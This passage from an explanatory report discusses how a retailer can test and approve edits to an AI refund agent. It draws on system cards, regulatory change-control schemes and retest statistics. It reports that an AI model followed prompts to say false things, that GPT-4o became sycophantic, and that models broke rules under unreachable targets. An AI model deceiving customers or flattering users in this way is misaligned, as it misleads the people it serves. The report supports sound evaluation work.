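A retailer that can't afford many tests of its own may hope to rely on the model developer's. Developers report tests of a model or product in documents called system cards, usually published at its release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports its main tests of harmful requests in two configurations. One is the model with no system prompt on the API, the connection other companies' software uses to reach it. The other is the model on claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, with a nearly final version of that service's system prompt.

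| Test of Fable 5.1 | API, no system prompt | claude.ai's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless responses to harmful requests | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Harmless responses to risky requests about disordered eating | 95.69% | 99.43% |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations about suicide and self-harm | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Appropriate conduct in long conversations about elections | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |
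| Refusals of harmless requests | 0% | 0.34% |

Harmful responses to single requests were about eleven times as common without the prompt (5.33%) as with it (0.47%). Anthropic graded these answers strictly, and many that it counted as harmful discouraged drug use but included procedural details. It also ran the tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production. The absolute rates are therefore a poor guide to real use, but the strict grading and missing safeguards don't explain the gap between the two configurations. The prompt made no clear difference in conversations about elections, so its effect depends on which property is being tested.

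A company that uses the API doesn't receive claude.ai's prompt, so some of the safety that Anthropic measured on claude.ai depends on instructions that the retailer's agent lacks. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that the preceding model, Mythos 5, had become worse at some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic had largely dealt with this by changing claude.ai's prompt, and was still working on a fix in training. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic encourages API developers to add safeguards to their own prompts.

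The card includes tests with tools. Anthropic tested Claude Code with the product's own system prompt and standard tools, and the model refused 90.3% of malicious requests. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 went along more often than recent Claude models with system prompts that asked it to say something false, if it judged the harm to be low. A support manager might write such an instruction, for example to have the agent say that a refused refund is still under review. But none of these tests used the retailer's five fields, payment tool or returns policy, and a test of refusing malware can't measure how often the agent pays a refund that isn't due.

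OpenAI and Google have also tested some of their own agents as complete products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 widely used agents, up to the end of 2025, and found agent-specific system cards for only four: OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Codex, Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and Anthropic's Claude Code. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Agent covered topics such as attempts to bypass its rules, false statements and help with cyberattacks. All four agents are the developers' own products, so their system cards provide little information about an agent that a customer has configured.

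Disclosure was poorest for the kind of product the retailer uses. For the index's 13 enterprise platforms, which companies use to build agents for their own work, 66% of the safety information that Staufer and colleagues looked for was not public. Across all 30 agents, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests and 23 had no information on testing by outsiders. Only four companies gave substantive comments when the researchers asked them to check their entries. Companies may have run tests without publishing them, but a customer can't rely on results it can't see.

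HubSpot's Breeze, one of the 13, lets business users build agents by filling in prompt templates. HubSpot says an outside firm tested the product's security but doesn't report the methods or results. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't foresee every use of its platform, and the customer can't inspect the underlying model. Either could reasonably assume that the other had tested how the model behaves in the customer's agent.

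### Do results about the model survive?

Some safety evaluations probably still hold after an edit. With no system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 99.90% of harmful requests about child safety, and claude.ai's prompt raised this only to 99.98%. In the refusal experiment described earlier, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. No developer could test every prompt its customers write, but nearly all of the agents in the index depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators can therefore concentrate on a handful of models.

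The evidence is weaker for long conversations and borderline requests. The rate of good conduct in conversations about self-harm differed by 34 percentage points between Anthropic's two configurations, and Qwen's refusals of malware requests nearly disappeared after tuning. Anthropic also wrote its prompt partly to make the model safer, whereas a retailer's prompt, written to settle complaints, could make the model less safe.

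Staufer and colleagues argue that evaluations should target the tools an agent actually uses, and that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure buyers. Their argument holds for undue refunds, which depend on the retailer's policy and don't appear in any developer's tests. But some earlier results can still hold after an edit. The retailer doesn't need 500 new conversations to confirm that its payment code still rejects a refund of 300 dollars. Tests of the deployed agent can also go out of date when the customers change.

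The sensible course is to decide separately for each property. For the refund agent, the courier-strike sentence would leave the following position.

| Property | What supported it in January | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Never pays more than 200 dollars in one refund | Payment code, if it enforces the ceiling | Still holds |
| Refuses to write malware | The model's training and its developer's tests | Probably still holds for clear requests; worth a brief check |
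| Transfers customers who report an injury | The escalation rule in the prompt | Test again |
| Rarely pays refunds that are not due | 500 conversations with an empty text box | Test again |
| Pays refunds that are due | Nothing, because the January test did not measure this | Test for the first time |

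## Which edits can be approved in advance?

The retailer's support team edits its agent about once a week, and the company's engineers, lawyers and head of support can't meet that often to review a one-sentence change. They could instead decide in advance which edits need no further approval. An approved range is the set of configurations that a review covered and that editors may use without a new review. In January, the reviewers tested one configuration, so that was the only one in the approved range.

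Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices also approve complicated systems that owners will want to change for years, and they can't examine every change. Their rules for changes that owners may make on their own are older and more detailed than anything written for AI agents.

### Aircraft software that airlines may change

Aircraft manufacturers commonly use a standard called DO-178C to show regulators that their software is safe. It lets manufacturers make part of a system user-modifiable, so that an airline can change that part without returning to the regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explained the idea at length in *Order 8110.49* (2003), which was written for the standard's previous edition. Its replacement, *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), still covers software reviews and inspections but has no chapter on user-modifiable software. The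 FAA guidance now in force, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), still provides for user-modifiable software but covers it in a few lines, so the 2003 order remains the better explanation.

Under the 2003 order, an airline's changes should not affect safety margins, what the aircraft can do, the crew's workload or the rest of the software. The manufacturer has to build a protection mechanism that keeps the modifiable part from interfering with everything else, and the mechanism has to meet the standard required for the system's most severe possible failure. Nobody should be able to breach it, by accident or on purpose.

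In return, the airline no longer has to show the regulator its changes to the user-modifiable part. The airline becomes responsible for version control, quality assurance and testing of that part. If it changes a protected part, it violates the approved design, and the aircraft may lose its certificate. Under the FAA order, the modifiable part can lose its "user-modifiable" classification if a change to it turns out to affect safety margins.

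The refund agent's payment code could meet this standard if separate code enforced each limit, because changing the refund window then couldn't affect the 200-dollar ceiling. The free-text box couldn't meet it, because the tone instruction, the courier-strike sentence and the escalation rule for injuries all reach the model in one prompt. Nothing prevents an edit to one sentence from changing how the model follows another, and Yang and colleagues found that models follow each requirement less reliably as the number of requirements grows. An aviation regulator would therefore not let staff freely edit any of that text while a safety rule depended on it. The retailer would first have to enforce the injury rule somewhere else, which a later section covers.

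### The nuclear industry's eight criteria

A US nuclear plant operates under a license that rests on a long safety analysis report. The report describes the plant and its procedures, the accidents that could happen, and the evidence that the plant would withstand them. Plants replace pumps and rewrite procedures all the time. Under section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations, whose current text is in the eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the operator can make such a change without asking the regulator if the license's technical specifications stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. It needs a license amendment if the change would:

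- more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident in the report, or the likelihood that important safety equipment malfunctions
- more than minimally increase the consequences of either
- create the possibility of a different type of accident, or of a malfunction with a different result
- exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- depart from the method of evaluation that the report used

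The operator decides for itself whether a change meets any of these criteria, but it must write down the basis for the decision. At least every 24 months, it sends the regulator a brief description of each change and a summary of the evaluation. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the license ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years.

The word "minimal" dates from a revision announced in the Federal Register (1999). Before that, a plant needed approval for any "unreviewed safety question", which included any change that might increase the probability of an accident even slightly. Such a rule would be unworkable for a retailer, because any new wording might slightly shift the model's answers, and no finite test can prove that it won't.

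Most of the criteria are easy to adapt to the retailer's agent. The retailer would ask whether an edit could more than minimally raise the rate of undue refunds or the amount lost in each, cause a kind of error that the January reviewers never considered, or alter the refund ceiling. The last criterion, whether an edit changes the method of evaluation, matters most where one person can edit both the agent and its tests, as Intercom's permissions allow. A support manager who drops the hardest 50 conversations from the January test has changed that method and would need approval even if the agent's own text stayed the same.

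The first criterion is harder to apply to a new sentence than to a new pump. An engineer can often calculate from physics how a pump will affect the plant. The team leader who wrote the courier-strike sentence had no way to calculate its effect on undue refunds, and could have written "no increase expected" in good faith. Screening questions work for an agent when the editor can answer them by looking at the edit, as with "Does this edit add a tool?", but questions about rates require a test result.

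Small increases can also add up. Under the eCFR text, the safety report includes the changes the operator has already made under the rule, so each new evaluation starts from the plant's current state. If the retailer allowed any edit that raised the rate of undue refunds by no more than 0.2 percentage points over the previous version, two dozen such edits could take the rate from 0.6% to 5.4%. The retailer avoids this by also comparing every version with the January baseline.

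### Medical devices with a plan for change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale, and a manufacturer normally needs another review for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, section 360e-4 of the U.S. Code's *Title 21* has offered an alternative. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers devices that use AI and recommends three parts:

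- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, validating and releasing them
- an assessment of their impact, meaning their benefits and risks and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks

The August 2025 guidance replaced a version from December 2024, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics transcribed in *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024). In the earlier guidance, the FDA recommended that a plan contain only a limited number of specific modifications, each linked to a test. The manufacturer sets the passing score before making the change. It then compares the new version with both the original device and the latest modified version, which addresses the problem of small increases that add up. If the new version fails, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. It can repeat the test only if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

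Every modification under the plan must also stay within the device's intended use, and a change to the plan itself will generally need a new application. A manufacturer that departs from its plan may be selling an unlawful device. The current FDA guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a modification still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

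Many manufacturers get a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. As another safeguard against gradual change, the U.S. Code lets them compare the new device only with the version of the existing one that the FDA cleared or approved, before any changes under a plan. Otherwise, a series of changes that the FDA never examined individually could become the standard for the next product.

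The developers of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring lung disease, used such a plan to update its model. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the shares of people with and without the disease whom it classifies correctly). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also had to confirm that the update did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

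Most manufacturers don't yet use these plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices authorized in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. The count doesn't show why the others had none. Some manufacturers may have had no changes in mind, and others may have found that predicting a change precisely enough took more work than applying again later.

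If the refund agent's reviewers approve a plan instead of a list of values, they don't have to test every future product in January. They can approve a type of change, the test it must pass and the passing score, and leave the support team to run the test when it makes a change of that type.

### When an edit makes a company a provider under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a comparable rule for high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or judge whether a person is creditworthy. The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, must put it through a conformity assessment before sale, and again after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the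 system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

Article 43(4) contains an exemption for systems that continue to learn in use. Changes do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act has much less detail on how a provider should test each change.

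A company that uses someone else's AI system in its business is a deployer, which has fewer duties. Under Article 25, it takes on the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, unless a contract allocates the duties differently
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
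- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

Deciding refunds is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so neither a longer refund window nor the courier-strike sentence would trigger Article 25. The danger for the retailer is the third case. Suppose it starts offering payment in installments, and a support manager types into the free-text box: "If a customer asks to pay monthly, judge from their order history whether they can afford it, and decline if not." The agent now assesses creditworthiness, so that sentence could make the retailer the provider of a high-risk system, responsible for risk management, technical documentation, human oversight and a conformity assessment. The vendor would ordinarily have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk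 system.

The size of an edit doesn't determine whether it changes the agent's purpose. Adding one sentence about installments changes the purpose, even though rewriting the whole prompt to improve refund answers does not. A retailer could therefore ask on the settings page, "Will the agent now make decisions about credit, jobs or insurance?" and send any edit that gets a "yes" to a lawyer.

As adopted, the Act applied the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties until, at the latest, December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. A company should check the amended text for the date that applies to it. The definition of a substantial modification doesn't specify how large an effect on compliance has to be to count, and Article 96 requires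 the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the definition. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models cover a different case, retraining the model itself, and set an indicative threshold of a third of the computing power used to train the original. Editing a prompt involves no training, so it can't reach that threshold.

### What the schemes have in common

All four schemes have a stated boundary, evidence for what lies inside it, some protection for what lies outside, and a record.

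| Scheme | Boundary | Evidence for changes inside it | Protection of the rest | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-modifiable aircraft software | The modifiable part and its permitted values | Safety assessment and tests before certification | A mechanism that the airline can't alter | The airline's version control |
| Nuclear plant changes | The technical specifications and eight criteria | A written evaluation of each change | A license amendment for anything that meets a criterion | Records, and a report at least every 24 months |
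| FDA change control plan | The listed modifications, within the intended use | Tests of each change against a score set in advance | A new application for anything else | The manufacturer's quality records and the device's labeling |
| EU AI Act | Changes planned at the first assessment | The conformity assessment | A new assessment after a substantial modification | Technical documentation |

The three approaches differ in when the evidence must be produced. The aircraft manufacturer produces it before the airline changes anything, so the airline can choose any permitted value immediately. The device manufacturer agrees on a test beforehand and runs it after each change. The nuclear operator agrees only on the criteria beforehand, then builds an argument for each change. For a language model, an argument is the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because nobody can yet predict from the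 wording alone how a sentence will affect the model.

Only aviation relies on a technical barrier. In the other schemes, a company could make a forbidden change, but the threat of legal action deters it. The retailer's support team faces no regulator, so a boundary that exists only in a policy document would depend on staff remembering it. The settings page can enforce part of that boundary by offering only approved values.

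### Testing combinations of settings

An editor who can change several settings can combine them in ways no reviewer has seen. The FAA order addresses this in a note on trim values, which are adjustable numbers that fine-tune a system. When there are several trim values, testing each one separately throughout its range is not generally acceptable, because some combinations might be unsafe even if each value is safe alone. Testing every combination is usually impossible, so the order generally requires approval of verified sets of values.

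The arithmetic shows why. Suppose that an agent has ten settings with four permitted values each. The number of configurations is:

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

Testing every configuration with 500 conversations each would take more than 524 million conversations. Software testers often settle for pairwise testing, in which every value of each setting appears at least once with every value of every other setting. Ten settings form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are 720 combinations to cover. Each configuration covers 45 of them, one for each pair of settings, so at least 16 configurations are needed, and 28 are enough.

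A tester can build the 28 as follows:

1. Start with a known table of 16 configurations for five settings, in which every two settings show all 16 combinations of their values.
2. Copy the table and place the copy beside the original, so that settings 6 to 10 repeat settings 1 to 5. This covers every pair except a setting and its own copy, such as 1 and 6, which always have matching values.
3. Add 12 configurations in which settings 1 to 5 all have one value and settings 6 to 10 all have a different one. There are 4 × 3 = 12 ways to choose the two values, which supplies the missing combinations.

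With 500 conversations for each of the 28 configurations, the test takes 14,000 conversations. That is feasible for software that simulates customers.

Pairwise testing can miss a failure that occurs only when three settings have particular values. Suppose the agent pays undue refunds only when the refund window is 60 days, gift returns are on and the tone is "brief", because that combination makes it skip the question about a gift receipt. Ten settings form 120 groups of three, each with 64 combinations of values, for a total of 7,680 combinations. The 28 configurations can cover at most 28 × 120 = 3,360 combinations, so at least 56% remain untested.

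How much this matters depends on how many settings a typical failure involves. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined reported failures in four kinds of software. One or two particular values were enough to trigger 70% of the failures in a web server and 97% of those in medical devices, and no failure needed more than six. These were ordinary programs, which usually respond to the same input in the same way. An agent can handle a bad combination correctly in one conversation and wrongly in the next, so each combination needs to be tested more than once. No comparable count exists for language-model agents.

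The retailer has few enough settings to avoid the problem. If its reviewers permit four refund ceilings, four windows and four tone sentences, software can test all 64 configurations. The results would hold only while the text in the free-text box stayed the same as during the tests.

Free text has no list of possible values that can be tested in advance. A 20-word instruction drawn from a 5,000-word vocabulary has about 10⁷⁴ possible wordings. Most are nonsense, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test. Pairwise testing reduces the number of combinations only when a tester can divide the configuration into separate settings with known values, which a sentence doesn't allow. Sorting sentences by topic wouldn't help much either. "Be understanding with customers who missed the deadline" and "Remind customers kindly that the deadline is firm" have the same topic and a similar tone,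 but could have opposite effects on refunds.

### Five edits to the refund agent

Combining these schemes gives the retailer three classes of edit. An editor can make a pre-approved edit at once, because reviewers have already tested the new value. A planned edit goes live only if it passes a test that reviewers chose in advance. Any other edit needs a new review. The table assumes that the reviewers repeat January's work with a wider set of configurations.

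| Edit | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund window from 30 days to 45 | Pre-approved | The payment code enforces the window, and reviewers tested 45 days with the other permitted settings |
| Tone changed to another sentence on an approved list | Pre-approved | Reviewers tested each sentence; a newly written one needs review |
| New product line under the existing returns policy | Planned | The purpose stays the same, and the team can run the refund tests with the new products |
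| Target of keeping refunds below 8% of conversations | New review | Whether the target is safe depends on how many customers are owed money |
| New tool that issues store credit | New review | The agent could make a kind of error that the first review never considered |

The refund window is the easiest case because it has a small set of values and code enforces it. Someone with authority over the budget still has to agree to the values, since a 60-day window could work correctly but cost more than the retailer can afford. If the reviewers only considered values up to 60 days, an edit to 75 falls outside the approved range, even though the settings page may accept any number up to 90.

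Free-text edits to tone can be risky because they go into the same prompt as the escalation rule. Le Jeune and colleagues also found that an instruction to be brief can make a model worse at correcting a customer's false claim. The approved list therefore makes tone a structured setting. Staff can't write their own wording, but they can change the agent's tone at any time without asking for approval.

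A new product line can fall into either of two classes. If the retailer adds lamps to its furniture range, the support team can run the refund test with lamp orders and release the change if the agent passes. Adding electric scooters raises issues that the original tests didn't cover. Scooter batteries can catch fire, so more customers may report injuries, and the agent may need to tell people not to post a damaged scooter back. The plan should therefore specify what kind of product it covers, just as an FDA plan has to keep a device within its intended use.

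The sales target shows that a number isn't automatically safe to leave to an editor. A field that accepted only 6%, 8% or 10% would be a structured setting, and reviewers could test all three values in January. But the test would reflect January's customers, and a target that the agent can meet honestly in an ordinary month may be out of reach during a courier strike. In experiments by Ling and colleagues, models often broke rules when a target was out of reach. No value is safe in all conditions, so no target can be approved in advance. The retailer could put the target on a manager's dashboard and leave it out of the agent's prompt.

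Adding a tool changes what the agent can do, and testing with the old tools can't reveal how. Removing a tool can be just as serious. If an administrator removes the tool that transfers conversations to a person, perhaps as a precaution, the agent can no longer follow its escalation rule.

### Risk tiers, and who assigns them

Cloud vendors have begun to recommend risk tiers for agents. AWS's *Augment change management to accommodate technical improvements and business requirements* classifies changes by technical scope (a prompt update, a tool change, a model change or a change of architecture) and business impact (none, a minor adjustment, a significant process change or an effect on legal compliance). A company uses the combination to decide who must approve a change, how much to document and how thoroughly to test. For example, a wording change with no business impact goes through quickly,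 while a new tool with compliance implications gets the full review.

Microsoft's three zones, described earlier, sort agents instead of changes. Every edit to the refund agent would get the same treatment because the agent handles money, so a corrected greeting would wait as long for approval as a new payment tool. The AWS grid works better for someone who edits the agent every week, but somebody has to judge a change's business impact before anyone has measured it. The team leader would probably have classified the courier-strike sentence as a prompt update with minor impact, and it would have gone live with little or no testing.

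Editors may always choose the lowest tier, some to save time but many in good faith, since people rarely write an instruction that they expect to cause harm. Setting the tier by word count won't fix this. For changes to older aircraft software, the FAA order rules out classifying a change as minor by counting lines of code, and requires an analysis of the change's impact. Its examples of possible minor changes include adjusting a value within a band that engineers had already tested and approved. A manufacturer can't use the minor route if the system has had difficulties in service or its use has changed.

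The retailer can adapt these rules so that the author's opinion matters less:

- The settings page assigns the class according to the field and the value. A listed refund window is pre-approved, and new free text always needs a review.
- An editor can move an edit to a stricter class but not to a looser one.
- If a field contributes to a serious error, its edits need review until somebody has found the cause.

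Some judgments remain, such as whether a lamp counts as the same kind of product as a chair. For those, the editor can write a short reason, as a nuclear operator does, and someone outside the support team can check a random sample. Suppose that an editor puts five edits in too low a class over six months, and each edit has a one-in-five chance of a check. The chance that the checker sees at least one of them is:

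1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Checking one in five edits is a reasonable way to find a habit of misclassifying them, but a poor way to stop any single edit, since four in five go unchecked. The checker also needs to know the refund policy to recognize a misclassified edit.

Stricter classes can also lead people to avoid review. AWS warns that when procedures are too heavy, teams bypass them for urgent changes and create an informal process that leaves no record. It recommends tracking how many changes go through and how long approval takes, then adjusting the tiers. Suppose the retailer sends every free-text edit to review, and a review takes three weeks. A team leader facing a courier strike may instead paste the instruction into a help article, where the agent will retrieve it and no approval rule applies.

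The retailer can relieve this pressure by widening the range where staff need it most. Its record of two dozen edits shows which requests recur. If several concern late deliveries, engineers can add a structured setting for courier disruption, with a start date, an end date and a choice of 0, 7 or 14 extra days. They can have the payment code apply the setting only to orders due between those dates. Reviewers can test the three choices once. The next time couriers strike, the team leader can set the dates, select 14 days and save the page, and the extension will end on the chosen date.

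## How much retesting does an edit need?

The retailer releases a planned edit only if it passes a test, and reviewers can't judge a new free-text instruction without test results. The retailer must decide what to measure in those tests and how many conversations to include. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described changes that passed their tests but made a product worse.

### Anthropic's 25-word limit

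In April 2026, Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. To shorten its answers in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, staff added a line to the system prompt: "Length limits: keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words." The line also limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that staff tested the line for several weeks, saw no decline in the evaluations they ran, and released it with the model on April 16. Anthropic was already investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse. As part of that work, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one, using a broader set of evaluations than before. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 with the line in place, and Anthropic removed it on April 20.

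Two earlier changes had also caused complaints. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning because long waits made the program seem frozen, then reversed the change on April 7 after users objected. On March 26, it released code that was supposed to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful. The bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline. Engineers at first struggled to distinguish this from normal variation in feedback.

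Anthropic then adopted stricter rules for Claude Code's system prompt:

- Staff run a broad set of tests for every change, separately for each model.
- They continue to remove lines one at a time to see what each one does.
- An instruction written for one model goes only to that model.
- Any change that might make the model less capable also gets a waiting period, a broader set of tests and a gradual release.

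The company doesn't report which evaluation score fell or how many tasks the evaluation contained. It says the line caused harm in combination with other prompt changes. Removing one line from the full prompt can reveal such an effect, because the other lines are still there. But if two lines each cause the same fault, the fault remains after removing only one.

### OpenAI's agreeable model

A larger test can't catch a fault it doesn't measure. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and fueled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the standard tests had looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the new version "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went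 ahead because users in a small trial had seemed to like it. OpenAI began restoring the old version on April 28, and the process took about a day.

This update involved retraining the model, so it was a much bigger change than a prompt edit. The retailer could still make the same mistake, because customers who receive refunds they aren't owed will probably rate the agent highly. OpenAI now lets concerns about behavior block a release even when the measurements look good. For the refund agent, an experienced support worker could read 30 conversations from the new version before release and have the authority to block the release.

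### How many conversations a comparison needs

Some rules should never fail, such as transferring a customer who reports an injury. If the agent breaks such a rule with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/n. If the agent transfers all 300 simulated customers who report an injury, the retailer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With no failures in 50 conversations, the bound is about 6%.

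January's three undue refunds in 500 conversations are also less precise than 0.6% sounds. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 1.7%.

Finding out whether an edit has made the agent worse takes many more conversations, because chance affects the results of both versions. If the old version fails at rate p₁ and the new one at rate p₂, each version needs about this many:

n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

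Here α is the chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good. The power, 1 − β, is the chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. The usual choices are 5% and 80%, which give z-values of 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. To tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%:

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

Distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from a 0.2% failure rate takes about 23,500 conversations per version. That is about ten times as many conversations as distinguishing 1% from 2%, because the failures are ten times rarer.

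If the retailer repeated its 500 conversations after an edit, the rate would have to rise from January's 0.6% to about 2.9%, nearly five times as high, for the retailer to have an 80% chance of noticing. It would detect a doubling to 1.2% only about one time in six.

Harder test cases reduce the number of conversations needed. If the retailer collects test cases in which persuasive customers get an undue refund 20% of the time, it can detect a rise to 30% with about 290 conversations per version. This can show whether an edit has made the agent easier to persuade, but it doesn't measure the failure rate among ordinary customers.

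### Running the same cases on both versions

The formula assumes that each version gets its own random sample of customers. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends giving both versions the same cases and analyzing the difference on each one. If some customers are hard for both versions, their difficulty largely cancels out. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of cases for a paired test, where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results:

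N = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table compares the two designs, using a correlation of 0.5 for the paired test.

| Difference to detect | Separate samples: conversations per version | Same cases on both versions: number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of 1% or 2% | 2,300 | 1,200 |
| Failure rate of 0.6% or 1.2% | 3,900 | 2,050 |
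| Failure rate of 0.1% or 0.2% | 23,500 | 12,400 |
| Success rate of 80% or 77% | 2,900 | 1,500 |

The last row may help explain how a 3% drop could escape weeks of testing at Anthropic, though the 80% is invented.

In 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the required sample size by a factor of 2.15. The saving may be smaller for the refund agent. If its rare failures fall on different customers each time, ρ is close to zero and pairing hardly helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that a model's answers usually varied more between runs than between questions, and recommends averaging repeated runs. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is evenly spread, answering each question twice removes a third of the variance, and four times removes half.

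Near-copies of a case add less information than new cases. Miller found that on one reading test with several questions about each passage, treating the questions as independent made the standard error about three times too small. If the retailer's software writes ten variations on each of 50 complaints, the 500 conversations could provide little more information than 50 would.

Pairing also shows which conversations changed. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had software rewrite prompts and counted the answers that each rewrite fixed and broke. On 49 questions about hearsay law, one rewrite fixed eight answers and broke nine. The overall score fell by only one answer, so a reviewer who saw only the score would have missed most of the changes. They ran each experiment with only one random seed, so some of the 17 changes may be due to chance. The retailer's reviewer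 should first read the conversations that the edit broke.

### False alarms from many test sets

A broader set of tests, like the one that exposed Anthropic's 25-word limit, also produces more false alarms, as extra trials do at Meta. If 20 independent test sets each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

Dividing the 5% among the 20 sets keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, but each set then needs about 4,400 conversations per version instead of 2,300 to tell 1% from 2%. A method that takes less testing is to rerun any set that raises an alarm, using new conversations, and act only if the difference appears again. This also keeps the overall false-alarm rate near 5%, but the chance of confirming a real doubling falls from 80% to 64%.

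Anthropic's 3% drop could have been a false alarm, since it appeared in only one evaluation, but it appeared in two models, which makes that less likely. Removing a line about length also had little downside. The retailer can likewise act on weak evidence when keeping the old wording is the safe choice.

Dividing the tests into groups helps because an overall score can hide a serious fault in one kind of conversation. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) groups similar test cases, runs a few from each group on the new version, and uses the agent's logs to predict which groups have worsened. The team then starts with the groups most likely to have worsened. In experiments with agents that repair software, this order found worsened groups sooner than a random order did. The retailer could begin with simpler groups, such as gifts, late parcels and replacements.

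### An automatic gate for prompt clauses

Software can apply a pass rule to every proposed edit. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated check for changes to the safety instructions and rules around a model. One language model reads recent failures and proposes a single change. The software rejects text that is too long or contains phrases such as "always comply", then runs the old and new versions on a set of test requests. A change passes if the rate of unsafe answers doesn't rise, the rate of refusals of harmless requests rises by no more than two percentage points, and at least one of the two rates falls.

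In the first experiment, the system made eleven distinct proposals. Five failed the first check, four failed the tests and two passed. One of the two had at first failed because a platform error had removed one result from the new version's set. Each version had given one unsafe answer, so the gate compared 1 in 89 (1.12%) with 1 in 90 (1.11%) and treated the difference as an increase. The researchers changed the gate to compare only requests with results under both versions, and the proposed clause passed. It reduced refusals of harmless requests from 33.3% to 26.7%.

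The missing row was easy to fix, but a rule against any increase is unreliable with so few results. Suppose that both versions give unsafe answers 1% of the time and that their failures are independent. With 90 results each, the gate will reject a harmless edit about a third of the time because the new version has more failures by chance. If the edit doubles the rate to 2%, the gate will still accept it about 40% of the time. Khan and colleagues saw something like a false rejection in a later experiment. The gate rejected a redesign because of one additional unsafe answer from Claude Haiku 4.5, but when they tested another model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on 290 new requests, the redesign was the only version that produced no unsafe answers.

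Their results also support Anthropic's rule of testing each model separately. The system had developed its first clauses on Haiku to reduce unnecessary refusals. With those clauses, GPT-5.3-Codex complied with 10.7% of harmful requests, up from 1.3% with no added instructions. Overall, the clauses made four unsafe answers safe and ten safe answers unsafe, a difference small enough to be chance. But GPT-5.3-Codex had already refused no harmless requests, so the clauses could only make its answers worse. The researchers then required each change to pass on both models.

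### When a language model grades the answers

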